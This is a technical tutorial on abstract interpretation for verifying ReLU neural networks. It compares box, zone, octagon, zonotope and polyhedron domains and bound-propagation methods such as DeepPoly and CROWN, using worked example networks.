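# Abstract interpretation of neural networks: convex abstraction and disjunctive analysis

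## ReLU networks as programs without loops

Abstract interpretation is a way of proving that a program behaves correctly on every input from a given set, without running it on each one. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in the late 1970s. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how the avionics industry uses the analyser Astrée to rule out run-time errors in C programs of up to a few million lines. A trained neural network is also a program, and since about 2018 researchers have applied abstract interpretation to networks. Much of this work concerns networks whose only non-linear operation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

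Verifying a network f means determining whether f(x) lies in a set C of acceptable outputs for every x in a set X of inputs. The usual example is local robustness, where X contains all images that differ by at most some small amount in each pixel from an image the network classifies correctly, and C contains the outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. If the property holds, no change of that size can make the network misclassify the image. Testing cannot settle whether it holds because X contains too many images. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8 with 84 bright pixels, each of which may become brighter. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10^1154 images.

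*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example of a property other than robustness, for a network that steers aircraft away from collisions by choosing the action with the lowest score. If the intruder is slow and more than 55,947 feet away, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. Here C is a bound on one number. Robustness can be expressed in the same way, since a network is robust on X if the correct label's score minus each rival label's score stays above 0 on all of X. The main task is therefore to compute the range of a single output, and both example networks below have only one output.

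### A network written out as code

A ReLU network alternates between two kinds of step. An affine step multiplies the incoming values by constants, adds them up and adds another constant. Then each result passes through a ReLU, which amounts to an if-statement. Here is the first example network, with inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1:

```
a = x1 - x2
b = x2
if a >= 0: c = a    else: c = 0
if b >= 0: d = b    else: d = 0
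f = c + d
```

The network computes the maximum of its two inputs. If x1 ≥ x2, then f = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1, and otherwise f = 0 + x2 = x2. For example, on the input (0.2, 0.7) the value of a is −0.5, so c is 0 and f is 0.7. On (0.7, 0.2), f is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Both inputs run from 0 to 1, so the exact range of f is [0, 1]. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), and the layout with two ReLUs comes from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024).

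The ReLU inputs a and b are called pre-activations. A ReLU is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive when it is negative (at 0, both branches give the same result). Choosing active or inactive for every ReLU gives an activation pattern, which is one path through the program. Once the pattern is fixed, every if-statement is decided and the rest of the program is affine, as in the two cases above. A network with n ReLUs has 2^n patterns, though often no input follows a given one.

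In the first example network, the pre-activation b never goes below 0, so only one branch of its if-statement can run and the neuron is stable. The pre-activation a ranges from −1 to 1, so its neuron is unstable. An analyser usually has only computed bounds l and u on a pre-activation, and it must treat the neuron as unstable whenever l < 0 < u. Loose bounds can therefore make a neuron that never switches count as unstable. This matters because all the difficulty comes from unstable neurons. As Albarghouthi notes, an analyser can replace a ReLU whose bounds lie on one side of 0 with a linear function, x or 0.

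### Conditional affine transformations

Gehr and colleagues defined the class of programs that their analysis covers. They call its members conditional affine transformations, or CAT functions, and build them by three rules:

- Any affine function f(x) = W·x + b, with a matrix W and a vector b, is a CAT function.
- If f1, …, fk are CAT functions, so is "case E1: f1(x), …, case Ek: fk(x)", which returns fi(x) for the first condition Ei that x satisfies.
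- The composition of two CAT functions is a CAT function.

The conditions, or guards, are conjunctions of comparisons of the form xi ≥ xj, xi ≥ 0 and xi < 0. A ReLU on the i-th entry of a vector leaves the vector unchanged if xi ≥ 0. If xi < 0, it multiplies the vector by an identity matrix with its i-th row set to zero. A layer of n ReLUs is a composition of n such functions.

Convolutional layers, the standard component of image classifiers, are also affine maps followed by ReLUs. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each sum is affine, so one large matrix, in which the same few weights recur, can compute them all. Gehr and colleagues write out this matrix for a 2×2 filter on a 4×4 image. It has nine rows, one for each filter position, and sixteen columns, one for each pixel. Each row holds the four filter weights in the columns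 of the pixels the filter covers, and zeros elsewhere.

The grammar allows comparisons between two entries because max pooling needs them. A max-pooling layer divides the image into small windows and keeps the largest value from each. As a CAT function, it first applies a permutation matrix that places the entries of each window next to one another, then one case distinction per window. A 2×2 window needs four cases, one for each entry that might be the largest, and each guard is a conjunction of three comparisons. For the values 0, 1, 2 and −4, the third guard holds, and its matrix keeps only the 2. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are not CAT functions, since no finite list of affine cases reproduces a curve.

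### Computing with sets

Lifting f from points to sets makes it possible to reason about all of X at once. The concrete transformer of f maps a set S to the set of all results, T(S) = {f(x) : x ∈ S}, and the verification question becomes whether T(X) ⊆ C. This concrete semantics of the program is exact, but for most networks it cannot be computed directly, because X is infinite and its image can consist of very many pieces.

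Abstract interpretation replaces arbitrary sets by sets with a short description. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions. The simplest is the box, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The concretisation γ(s) of a description s is the set of points for which it stands. An abstract transformer T# carries descriptions to descriptions, and it is sound if

T(γ(s)) ⊆ γ(T#(s)) for every description s.

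A sound transformer produces a new set that contains every value the program step can produce from the old one, and possibly values it cannot. Sound transformers compose, so an analyser can go through the program line by line, updating a single set description. If the final set lies inside C, the property holds for every input in X. Otherwise the analysis is inconclusive, because the property may be false, or it may be true and the enclosure too large to prove it. In classical program analysis, the second case is called a false alarm.

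Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the affine map that sends (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2). The property to prove is that the first output never falls below −2. It holds, since the first outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2. But the smallest box around the four points, [0, 2] × [1, 3], also contains the corner (0, 3), which is not one of the inputs and would give a first output of −3, so the analysis with boxes cannot prove the property. A zonotope, a centrally symmetric polytope that can have slanted sides, gives a lower bound of −2, which proves the property.

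An analysis is complete if it proves every true property or, equivalently for ranges, if it always returns exact bounds. Making each step as tight as the domain allows does not guarantee completeness. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) points out that composing two best possible transformers need not give the best transformer for the composition. An example in Albarghouthi's textbook adds x and −x for x in [0, 1], so the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range [−1, 0] for −x, but then gives [−1, 1] for the sum, which is the tightest range that can be derived from the two intervals alone.

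These definitions use real numbers, but computers round their results. Urban and Miné ask for an explicit statement of this limitation when a tool is sound only for idealised arithmetic.

### The rule for an if-statement

For affine steps the transformer is a matter of pushing a shape through a matrix. For a case distinction, Gehr and colleagues use the standard rule of program analysis: intersect the current set with each guard, transform each part by the function that belongs to its case, and enclose the results in a single set. As a formula,

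T#(s) = ⊔ᵢ fᵢ#(s ⊓ Eᵢ).

The result of the meet ⊓ must contain every point of γ(s) that satisfies the guard. The result of the join ⊔ must contain every point of the sets it combines. If both conditions hold and the affine transformer is sound, the analysis of the whole network is sound.

To apply the rule to the first example network, suppose the domain can represent any convex polygon. After the two affine assignments, the pair (a, b) fills the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The guard a ≥ 0 keeps the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where c = a, so the triangle is unchanged. The guard a < 0 keeps the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), where c = 0, which flattens the triangle onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). This segment is already a side of the first triangle, so the join adds nothing. In the second if-statement, no point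 satisfies b < 0, so the meet with that guard is empty and the join again adds nothing. Over the remaining triangle, c + d runs from 0 to 1, which is the exact range.

The join happens to lose no precision here. The union of two convex sets is generally not convex, so a join that must return one convex set fills the gap between them with points that no input reaches.

### What the absence of loops changes

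Loops, more than if-statements, are the main difficulty in analysing ordinary programs. The analyser has to find a set of states that the loop body maps into itself, and it searches for one by applying the body repeatedly until the set stops growing. For a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1, the interval is [0, 1] after one round and [0, 2] after two, and it may keep growing forever. Analysers therefore use widening, a deliberate overshoot that, for instance, replaces a growing upper bound with infinity. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations* describes the classical analysis with convex polyhedra as approximating each operation soundly and taking extra measures to ensure that the computation terminates.

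Values in a feedforward network flow in one direction, so the analysis needs only one pass from the inputs to the outputs. A recurrent network, which processes sequences, runs one round for each element of its input. For a fixed input length, one can therefore unroll the loop by writing the rounds out one after another, as Albarghouthi explains.

Because a ReLU network has no loops, its analysis needs neither a fixed-point search nor widening, two large sources of imprecision in program analysis. Zonotopes and polyhedra also lose no precision in the affine steps, because both domains compute affine maps exactly. If such a domain also represents X exactly, as both do when X is a box, all the lost precision comes from the guards and joins. With polyhedra the guards are exact too, since a polyhedron cut by a half-space is again a polyhedron. A zonotope cut this way is usually no longer a zonotope,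 so the meet has to add some points. Some analyses replace the separate guards and joins with a direct enclosure of the ReLU's graph, and they lose precision in that enclosure instead. Boxes are less precise than any of these because they lose precision in the affine steps. In the first example network, the smallest box around the parallelogram has twice its area, and the upper bound for f is 2, while the exact maximum is 1.

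Without loops, verification also becomes decidable. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic tool that gives the right answer for every program, but for a ReLU network one could in principle solve a linear problem for each activation pattern. Singh and colleagues note that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is still NP-complete, so no known algorithm runs in polynomial time on all of them.

The analyst still has to decide how to handle the join, a choice that Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021), in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra*, describe as familiar from program analysis. One can convexify the possible values of the neurons at every layer, which scales well but is imprecise, or analyse every case separately without joining, which is precise but potentially exponential. There are also heuristics in between, which program analysts developed long before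 anyone applied them to neural networks. Convexification is attractive because it can handle large networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepPoly, a widely used convex analysis, on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons.

### The second example network

The maximum is a mild test, since its two cases happen to fit together. Mao and colleagues constructed a nastier network, with inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1:

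```
a1 = -x1 - 1.5*x2 - 0.5
a2 = -x1 + 1.5*x2 - 0.5
u1 = ReLU(a1)
u2 = ReLU(a2)
f  = ReLU(u1 - 1) + ReLU(1 - u1) + ReLU(u2 - 1) + ReLU(1 - u2)
```

Since ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, the last line computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, the distance from u = (u1, u2) to (1, 1) measured along the axes. Both a1 and a2 run from −3 to 2, and u1 and u2 run from 0 to 2, so all six ReLUs are unstable.

To find the exact range by hand, add the first two lines. The terms in x2 cancel and a1 + a2 = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1 because x1 is at least −1. With this fact the four cases of the first layer are short work:

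| Case | Values that u takes | Values of f |
|---|---|---|
| a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0 | the triangle u1 ≥ 0, u2 ≥ 0, u1 + u2 ≤ 1 | 2 − u1 − u2, from 1 to 2 |
| a1 ≥ 0, a2 < 0 | the segment u2 = 0, 0 ≤ u1 ≤ 2 | 1 + \|u1 − 1\|, from 1 to 2 |
| a1 < 0, a2 ≥ 0 | the segment u1 = 0, 0 ≤ u2 ≤ 2 | 1 + \|u2 − 1\|, from 1 to 2 |
| a1 < 0, a2 < 0 | the point (0, 0) | 2 |

The reachable values of u form a triangle with a spike along each axis, and the exact range of f is [1, 2]. The input (−1, 0) gives u = (0.5, 0.5) and the minimum, f = 1. The input (1, 0) switches both neurons off and gives the maximum, f = 2. No input gives f = 0, because u would have to equal (1, 1), and then a1 + a2 would be 2.

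## Convex domains carried forward layer by layer

The rule for if-statements works with any abstract domain that has an affine step, a meet and a join, so the analyst still has to choose a domain. Program analysts had built several families of convex sets before anyone tried to verify large networks. On the first example network, where f never exceeds 1, these domains give upper bounds between 1 and 2.

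### Boxes

A box keeps only the bounds l and u of each neuron, so it doesn't record how neurons vary together. To bound a weighted sum from above, the analyser takes the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The guard x ≥ 0 raises l to 0 if it was negative. The join takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds. For an unstable ReLU, the active branch gives [0, u], the inactive branch gives 0, and the join is [0, u].

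In the first example network, this puts c and d each in [0, 1], so the upper bound for f = c + d is 2. To reach 2, an input would need x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 1, and therefore x1 = 2.

Some of this loss is easy to repair. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, store an expression for each neuron alongside its interval. If y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2 with both inputs in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts y1 + y2 in [−1, 3], but the expressions add up to 2·x1, which lies in [0, 2]. At an unstable ReLU, however, the method replaces the expression with a new symbol that has only a lower and an upper bound. In the first example network, c becomes such a symbol, f becomes c + x2, and the upper bound on f is still 2. Tracking the affine steps exactly does not help here, because the new symbol loses the relation between the ReLU's output and x2.

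### Zones and octagons

A zone is a box with an added bound, x − y ≤ k, on the difference between each pair of variables. *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* introduced a domain of zones for program analysis. Miné extended it in *The Octagon Abstract Domain* to constraints ±x ± y ≤ k, which also bound sums. These sets are called octagons because they have at most eight sides in two dimensions.

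Both domains store their constraints in a matrix with one entry for each ordered pair of variables. A zone needs one extra variable that always equals 0, so that x ≤ k also becomes a bound on a difference. An octagon lists every variable twice, once as x and once as −x, so that x + y ≤ k becomes a bound on the difference between x and −y. Different matrices can describe the same set, so the analyser tightens the entries. It uses a shortest-path algorithm to derive, for example, x − z ≤ 5 from x − y ≤ 2 and y − z ≤ 3. For octagons, it also combines x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2 into x + y ≤ 3.

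Applying a guard loses no precision if the guard has the form of the domain's own constraints, as the comparisons in ReLU and max-pooling layers do. The join keeps the weaker of the two bounds in each entry, which gives the smallest octagon containing both pieces. The affine step is harder to handle precisely. Miné gives exact rules for assignments such as x := x + k and x := y + k. For a general expression, the fallback drops everything known about x and computes a new interval for it. This approach suits programs full of counters and array indices, but in a network nearly every assignment is a weighted sum of many neurons. Singh, Laurel and colleagues conclude that zones and octagons are as imprecise as boxes at these assignments and require more computation.

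The first example network falls outside the exact cases because a = x1 − x2 involves two variables. With the fallback, octagons give the same upper bound as boxes, 2. A more careful affine step would compute the smallest octagon around the reachable pairs (a, b). These pairs fill the parallelogram with sides on b = 0, b = 1, a + b = 0 and a + b = 1. This parallelogram is an octagon, so the analysis then finds the exact bound of 1. Zones would still give 2, because they can bound differences of variables but not the sum a + b. The exact octagon result depends on the weights being 1 and −1. If a were x1 − 2·x2, the slanted sides would lie on a + 2·b = 0 and a + 2·b = 1, which no octagon constraint can express.

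### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron by an affine form,

x̂ = α0 + α1·ε1 + … + αp·εp,

in which the noise symbols ε1, …, εp range independently over [−1, 1]. Neurons that share a noise symbol vary together. An affine step combines the coefficients and loses nothing. Yang and colleagues list zonotopes among the domains that cannot encode general affine steps precisely, but this is a mistake, since a weighted sum of affine forms is again an affine form.

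For the first example network, the forms before the ReLUs are

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1, x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε2,
a = 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2, b = 0.5 + 0.5·ε2.

A stable ReLU either copies the form or replaces it with 0. For an unstable ReLU, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) propose a direct transformer in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* and implement it in a verifier called DeepZ. They enclose the graph of y = ReLU(x) over [l, u] in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ, and choose λ to minimize the area.

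Suppose first that λ is at most u/(u − l). The lower side is the line y = λ·x, which touches the graph at 0, and the upper side passes through the point (u, u). The vertical distance between them is (1 − λ)·u, so the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper slopes the upper side has to pass through (l, 0) instead. The area is then λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows with λ. The minimum is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), where the upper side passes through both points. The vertical distance there is −u·l/(u − l). Writing μ for half of it, the new form is

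ŷ = λ·x̂ + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l / (2·(u − l)).

The line λ·x + μ runs through the middle of the parallelogram, and the new noise symbol covers the distance to either side.

For the neuron a, with l = −1 and u = 1, this gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. The neuron b is stable, so d = b, and

c = 0.25 + 0.25·ε1 − 0.25·ε2 + 0.25·ε3,
f = c + d = 0.75 + 0.25·ε1 + 0.25·ε2 + 0.25·ε3.

So f lies in [0, 1.5]. This is tighter than the box bound because ε2 enters d with coefficient 0.5 and c with −0.25, so half of it cancels.

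Choosing the smallest area is a reasonable heuristic, but it does not guarantee the best bound on the output. For f, the upper bound is 2 − λ for slopes up to 1/2 and 1 + λ for steeper ones, so the heuristic happens to choose the best slope. If the output is d − c instead, the exact maximum is again 1, but the upper bound is 1 + λ for every slope. The best choice is then λ = 0, and the DeepZ bound of 1.5 is unnecessarily loose. With λ = 0 the parallelogram is a rectangle and the result is the same as with boxes, so a box can give a tighter bound than the smallest-area zonotope. Singh, Laurel and colleagues also note that the DeepZ transformer is in theory no more precise than the one for boxes, partly because it admits negative outputs. Here, c can go down to −0.5. They find it more precise in practice because it records how y depends on x.

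### Splitting and joining zonotopes

In AI2, the analyser that Gehr and colleagues built, meets and joins over-approximate intersections and unions. To intersect a zonotope with a guard, AI2 narrows the ranges of the noise symbols as far as the guard allows, but the result can still contain points that violate the guard.

A hand calculation on the first example network shows how this recipe compares with DeepZ. The guard a ≥ 0 amounts to ε1 ≥ ε2, which narrows neither range, so the active branch keeps the whole parallelogram. The guard a < 0 also narrows neither range, and the inactive branch then sets the first coordinate to 0, which flattens the parallelogram onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). This segment lies inside the parallelogram, so the join returns the parallelogram unchanged. Over the parallelogram, the sum of the two coordinates runs from 0 to 1, which is the exact range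 of f, while DeepZ gives an upper bound of 1.5. For d − c, DeepZ gives the tighter upper bound, since the parallelogram gives 2.

Neither method is better on every output. The intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, so two sound zonotopes may not combine into a better one. Singh, Laurel and colleagues use this to explain why an unstable ReLU has no best zonotope transformer, only more or less useful heuristics.

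DeepZ clearly needs less computation than AI2. AI2 handles the ReLUs of a layer one after another, and each needs a slow join. The DeepZ transformer changes only the form of y, so it can process all the ReLUs of a layer in parallel, each in time proportional to the number of noise symbols. Singh, Gehr and colleagues compared the two on a network with 610 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. AI2 was much slower and proved fewer properties, so the lucky result on f is not typical.

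DeepZ also scaled to a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons, which was trained with a method designed to make proofs easier. It proved 97% of the robustness properties for changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), in 133 seconds on average. On a smaller network trained in the same way, the share of properties proved fell from 97% to 37% when the permitted change rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Larger changes also take longer to analyse, because they make more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol.

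### Convex polyhedra

Cousot and Halbwachs (1978), in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, introduced the domain of convex polyhedra, which allows any finite set of linear inequalities between the variables. A guard adds an inequality. Affine steps and guards are both exact, so all the lost precision comes from the join, which replaces the two pieces with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both.

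For the first example network, the hull is the triangle from the previous section, and the upper bound is 1. The union of the two branches is convex here, but the bound would be exact even if it were not. Every point of a convex hull is a weighted average of points in the original set. An affine function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at those points, which cannot exceed the largest of them. An affine output therefore has the same maximum over a set as over its hull, so taking the hull just before the output does not loosen the bound.

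Taking a hull can make the analysis less precise when another ReLU follows. The average of −1 and 1 is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0, but the average of ReLU(−1) and ReLU(1) is 0.5. Filling in the points between two reachable ones can thus create outputs outside the hull of the true outputs. This can happen within a single layer if the analyser takes a hull after each neuron. Singh, Laurel and colleagues note that the order in which it processes the neurons can then affect the result. The first example network avoids the problem because it has only one unstable neuron.

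Polyhedra are nevertheless rare in network verification because they take too much time and memory. The table compares the domains for a layer of n neurons with n inputs, where p is the number of noise symbols in the zonotope. Storage and times omit constant factors.

| Domain | Storage | Time | Upper bound for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | n | n² for the affine step | 2 |
| Zones | n² | n³ per operation | 2 |
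| Octagons | n² | n³ per operation | 2 (1 with the best affine step) |
| Zonotopes | n·p | n²·p for the affine step | 1.5 |
| Polyhedra | exponential in the worst case | exponential in the worst case | 1 |

The exponential entries come from the hull, which can be far more complicated than the pieces that go into it. For example, in 20 dimensions there are 40 points at distance 1 from the origin along the axes, two per axis. Their hull has 2^20 faces, so describing it takes more than a million inequalities. Yang and colleagues attribute the exponential time and memory that polyhedra need to the join at each ReLU.

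The same problem arose earlier in program analysis. Venet, in *The Gauge Domain*, calls polyhedra an elegant and precise solution that is impractical for programs of realistic size, again because of the convex hull. Gehr and colleagues tried polyhedra in AI2 but reported no results because the analysis took several days on their smallest networks, which had three layers of 20 neurons.

### The comparison in AI2

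Since polyhedra were impractical, Gehr and colleagues tested whether zonotopes improved on boxes enough to justify the extra computation. They took ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They modelled brightening by letting every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ independently take any higher value up to 1. Six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085 gave 60 properties for each dataset. A box represents such a set of images exactly, so neither domain loses precision at the input.

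On the largest fully connected networks, with nine layers of 200 neurons, the results were as follows:

| Network | Proved with boxes | Proved with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 200 | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

On the MNIST network, boxes proved nothing for any δ above 0.005, while zonotopes proved at least half of the properties overall. On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes proved none of the properties for δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, while zonotopes proved 80% of them. The gap was smaller on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where the two domains proved the same properties for the two largest values of δ. Zonotopes took less than ten seconds per property on average on the fully connected MNIST networks. AI2 could also keep a limited number of zonotopes instead of one, which proved even more properties.

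Ten images per dataset is a small sample, and an unproved property may be false. The boxes also did badly because AI2 checks a property on the final set of outputs, which with boxes means comparing a separate interval for each score. Singh, Laurel and colleagues give an example of a small network where this comparison fails. Boxes put the correct score o0 in [0.6, 2.3] and the competing score o1 in [−1.3, 1.6], and these intervals overlap, so the property isn't proved. Zonotopes prove it because the affine form of o0 − o1 has a lower bound of about 0.12.

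But the last layer of that network is affine, and the difference between the scores is 1.5 − x5 + 2·x6, where x5 and x6 are the layer's inputs. Boxes put x5 in [0.1, 1.3] and x6 in [0, 0.5]. If the analyser subtracts the scores before it computes bounds, boxes give a lower bound of 0.2, which proves the property by a wider margin than zonotopes do. Some of the gap in AI2's results may also come from computing bounds before subtracting. It is hard to believe that this explains the whole gap, given 11 proofs against 43 on a nine-layer network, and the experiment remains good evidence that relations between neurons matter.

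### What has replaced AI2's analysis

DeepZ replaced the split and join within the same year, and later domains also changed the shapes. A star set is a zonotope with linear constraints on its noise symbols. It can represent a guard exactly, but the analyser must solve linear programs to find a neuron's bounds. Singh, Laurel and colleagues describe hexatopes and octatopes, which allow only difference constraints (zones) or octagon constraints on the noise symbols. The affine step is exact because the constraints apply to the noise symbols rather than the neurons, and the restricted form makes the linear programs easier to solve.

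Boxes are still used because they require so little computation. Many verifiers run them first and save slower analyses for the properties that remain unproved, and some training methods use them to produce networks that are easier to verify. For the main analysis, the most influential successor is the domain used by DeepPoly and CROWN, two verifiers that appeared soon after AI2. It gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, which, unlike in DeepZ, need not be parallel. Neither this domain nor the zonotope domain can represent every shape the other can, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues report that the DeepPoly domain is often more precise in practice.

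## Linear bounds substituted back to the input

DeepPoly and CROWN give each neuron a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. To bound a quantity, the analyser replaces each neuron in it with one of that neuron's two bounds and continues layer by layer until only the inputs remain. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this procedure as CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced nearly the same one as DeepPoly. Most current tools use methods from this family, which is called bound propagation.

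### The triangle relaxation

Consider an unstable neuron y = ReLU(x) with l ≤ x ≤ u. Its graph has two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set around them is the triangle with these three corners:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

The boundary of the third inequality is the chord joining the ends of the graph. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, half that of the DeepZ parallelogram.

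The triangle has two lower sides, but DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per neuron to avoid exponentially many substitutions. If each neuron had two lower bounds, an expression containing p neurons with positive weights could be substituted in 2^p ways, and the number would multiply again at the next layer. The bound y ≥ α·x is valid for any α between 0 and 1, since α·x is at most 0 for negative x and at most x for positive x. DeepPoly chooses α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower bound and the chord. These areas are u·(u − l)/2 and −l·(u − l)/2 respectively, so it picks α = 0 when u ≤ −l.

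The upper bound requires no similar choice. Zhang and colleagues also allow steeper lines through (l, 0), but these lie above the chord everywhere else on the interval. The same approach works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because it requires only one line above the curve and one below it between l and u.

### Back-substitution step by step

To find an upper bound on some quantity, the analyser proceeds as follows:

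1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its upper linear bound, and each output that has a negative weight with its lower linear bound.
3. The expression now contains pre-activations. Replace each with the affine expression that defines it, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the earlier layers until only inputs remain.
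5. Maximise the resulting linear expression over X.

Computing a lower bound swaps the two choices in step 2 and replaces the maximum in step 5 with a minimum. If X is a box, step 5 uses the interval rule for weighted sums. If X is a Euclidean ball, the maximum is the linear expression's value at the centre plus the radius times the length of the coefficient vector.

In the first example network, the neuron c = ReLU(a) has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper bound is c ≤ 0.5·a + 0.5. The neuron d is stable and equals x2. Substituting gives

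f = c + d ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + x2 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

Inserting the intervals for a and b one step earlier would give an upper bound of 2. Substituting back to the inputs lowers it to 1.5, because half of x2 cancels. DeepZ gives the same upper bound, since its parallelogram has the same chord as its upper side. The lower bound is α·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 ≥ 0, which is exact for every α.

DeepPoly does better than DeepZ when the lower bound on c matters. For the output d − c, DeepZ gave an upper bound of 1.5. DeepPoly uses α = 0, so c ≥ 0 and d − c ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and the upper bound of 1 is exact. On the small network where zonotopes gave a lower bound of about 0.12 for the difference between two scores, Singh, Laurel and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 0.2 by back-substitution. The difference equals 0.2 at the input (0.6, 0.7), so this bound cannot be improved.

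With several unstable neurons, the errors add up. An example by Singh, Gehr and colleagues contains the sum ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) for inputs between −1 and 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, back-substitution gives 3, and the exact maximum is 2.

Step 2 needs the bounds l and u of every unstable neuron, which the analyser finds by running the same procedure on each pre-activation. It therefore works through the layers from first to last, substituting back to the input each time. For L layers of n neurons, the pass for one neuron takes time proportional to n²·L, so the passes for all n·L neurons take time proportional to n³·L². Stopping the substitution after a few layers and inserting intervals there saves time but misses any cancellation in earlier layers.

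### Choosing the slope by gradient ascent

DeepPoly's rule for choosing α does not depend on the quantity being bounded. Suppose the output of the first example network were c − a/2. This would require one more stable neuron to pass on x1. Since ReLU(a) − a/2 = |a|/2, the output is half the distance between the two inputs, and its minimum is 0. Back-substitution gives the lower bound (α − 1/2)·a, which can fall to −|α − 1/2|. Both of DeepPoly's slopes therefore give −0.5, while α = 1/2 gives the exact minimum of 0.

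*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method, now known as α-CROWN, that finds such slopes automatically. Each unstable neuron gets its own α. Back-substitution is mostly a chain of matrix products, so a program can compute how the final bound changes with every α at once. To raise a lower bound, α-CROWN moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that increases it, resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint, and repeats. Every choice along the way is sound, so the search can stop at any time. (The paper's printed formula minimises the lower bound over α, which must be a slip, because the tightest lower bound is the largest.) *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) applies a similar search to zones, octagons and polyhedra in ordinary program analysis.

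The main alternative is to pass the inequalities of all the triangles to a linear-programming solver, which can use both lower sides of each triangle. Xu and colleagues point out that, for the same values of l and u, the best slopes still give the same bound as the linear program. Adding y ≥ 0 with weight 1 − α to y ≥ x with weight α gives y ≥ α·x, so choosing α means choosing how to combine the two sides. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program with fixed l and u, because it can also optimise the slopes used to compute l and u, and a narrower interval lowers the chord. It also doesn't need a solver. On their poster for the paper, Xu and colleagues estimate that CROWN's bounds are about 100 times faster to compute than those from linear programming.

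No choice of α improves the bound of 1.5 in the first example network. The neuron c enters f with a positive weight, so step 2 uses the chord, which has no free slope. Tighter values of l and u would lower the chord, but −1 and 1 are already exact. Linear programming doesn't improve the bound either, because at x1 = x2 = 1 the pre-activation a is 0 and the triangle allows c = 0.5, which makes f = 1.5. A bound below 1.5 requires relaxing several neurons together or splitting into cases.

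### Two sources of loss

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why bound propagation loses precision at a ReLU layer. Geometric loss occurs when the analyser assumes a larger set of pre-activations than the network can produce. Functional loss occurs when the linear function is not the best one for the assumed set.

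In the first example network, the reachable pairs (a, b) fill a parallelogram. Bound propagation instead uses the linear function 0.5·a + b + 0.5, which lies above ReLU(a) + b on the whole rectangle −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1. Both functions have a maximum of 2 on the rectangle, so there is no functional loss. The loss is geometric, because the rectangle includes the unreachable corner (1, 1).

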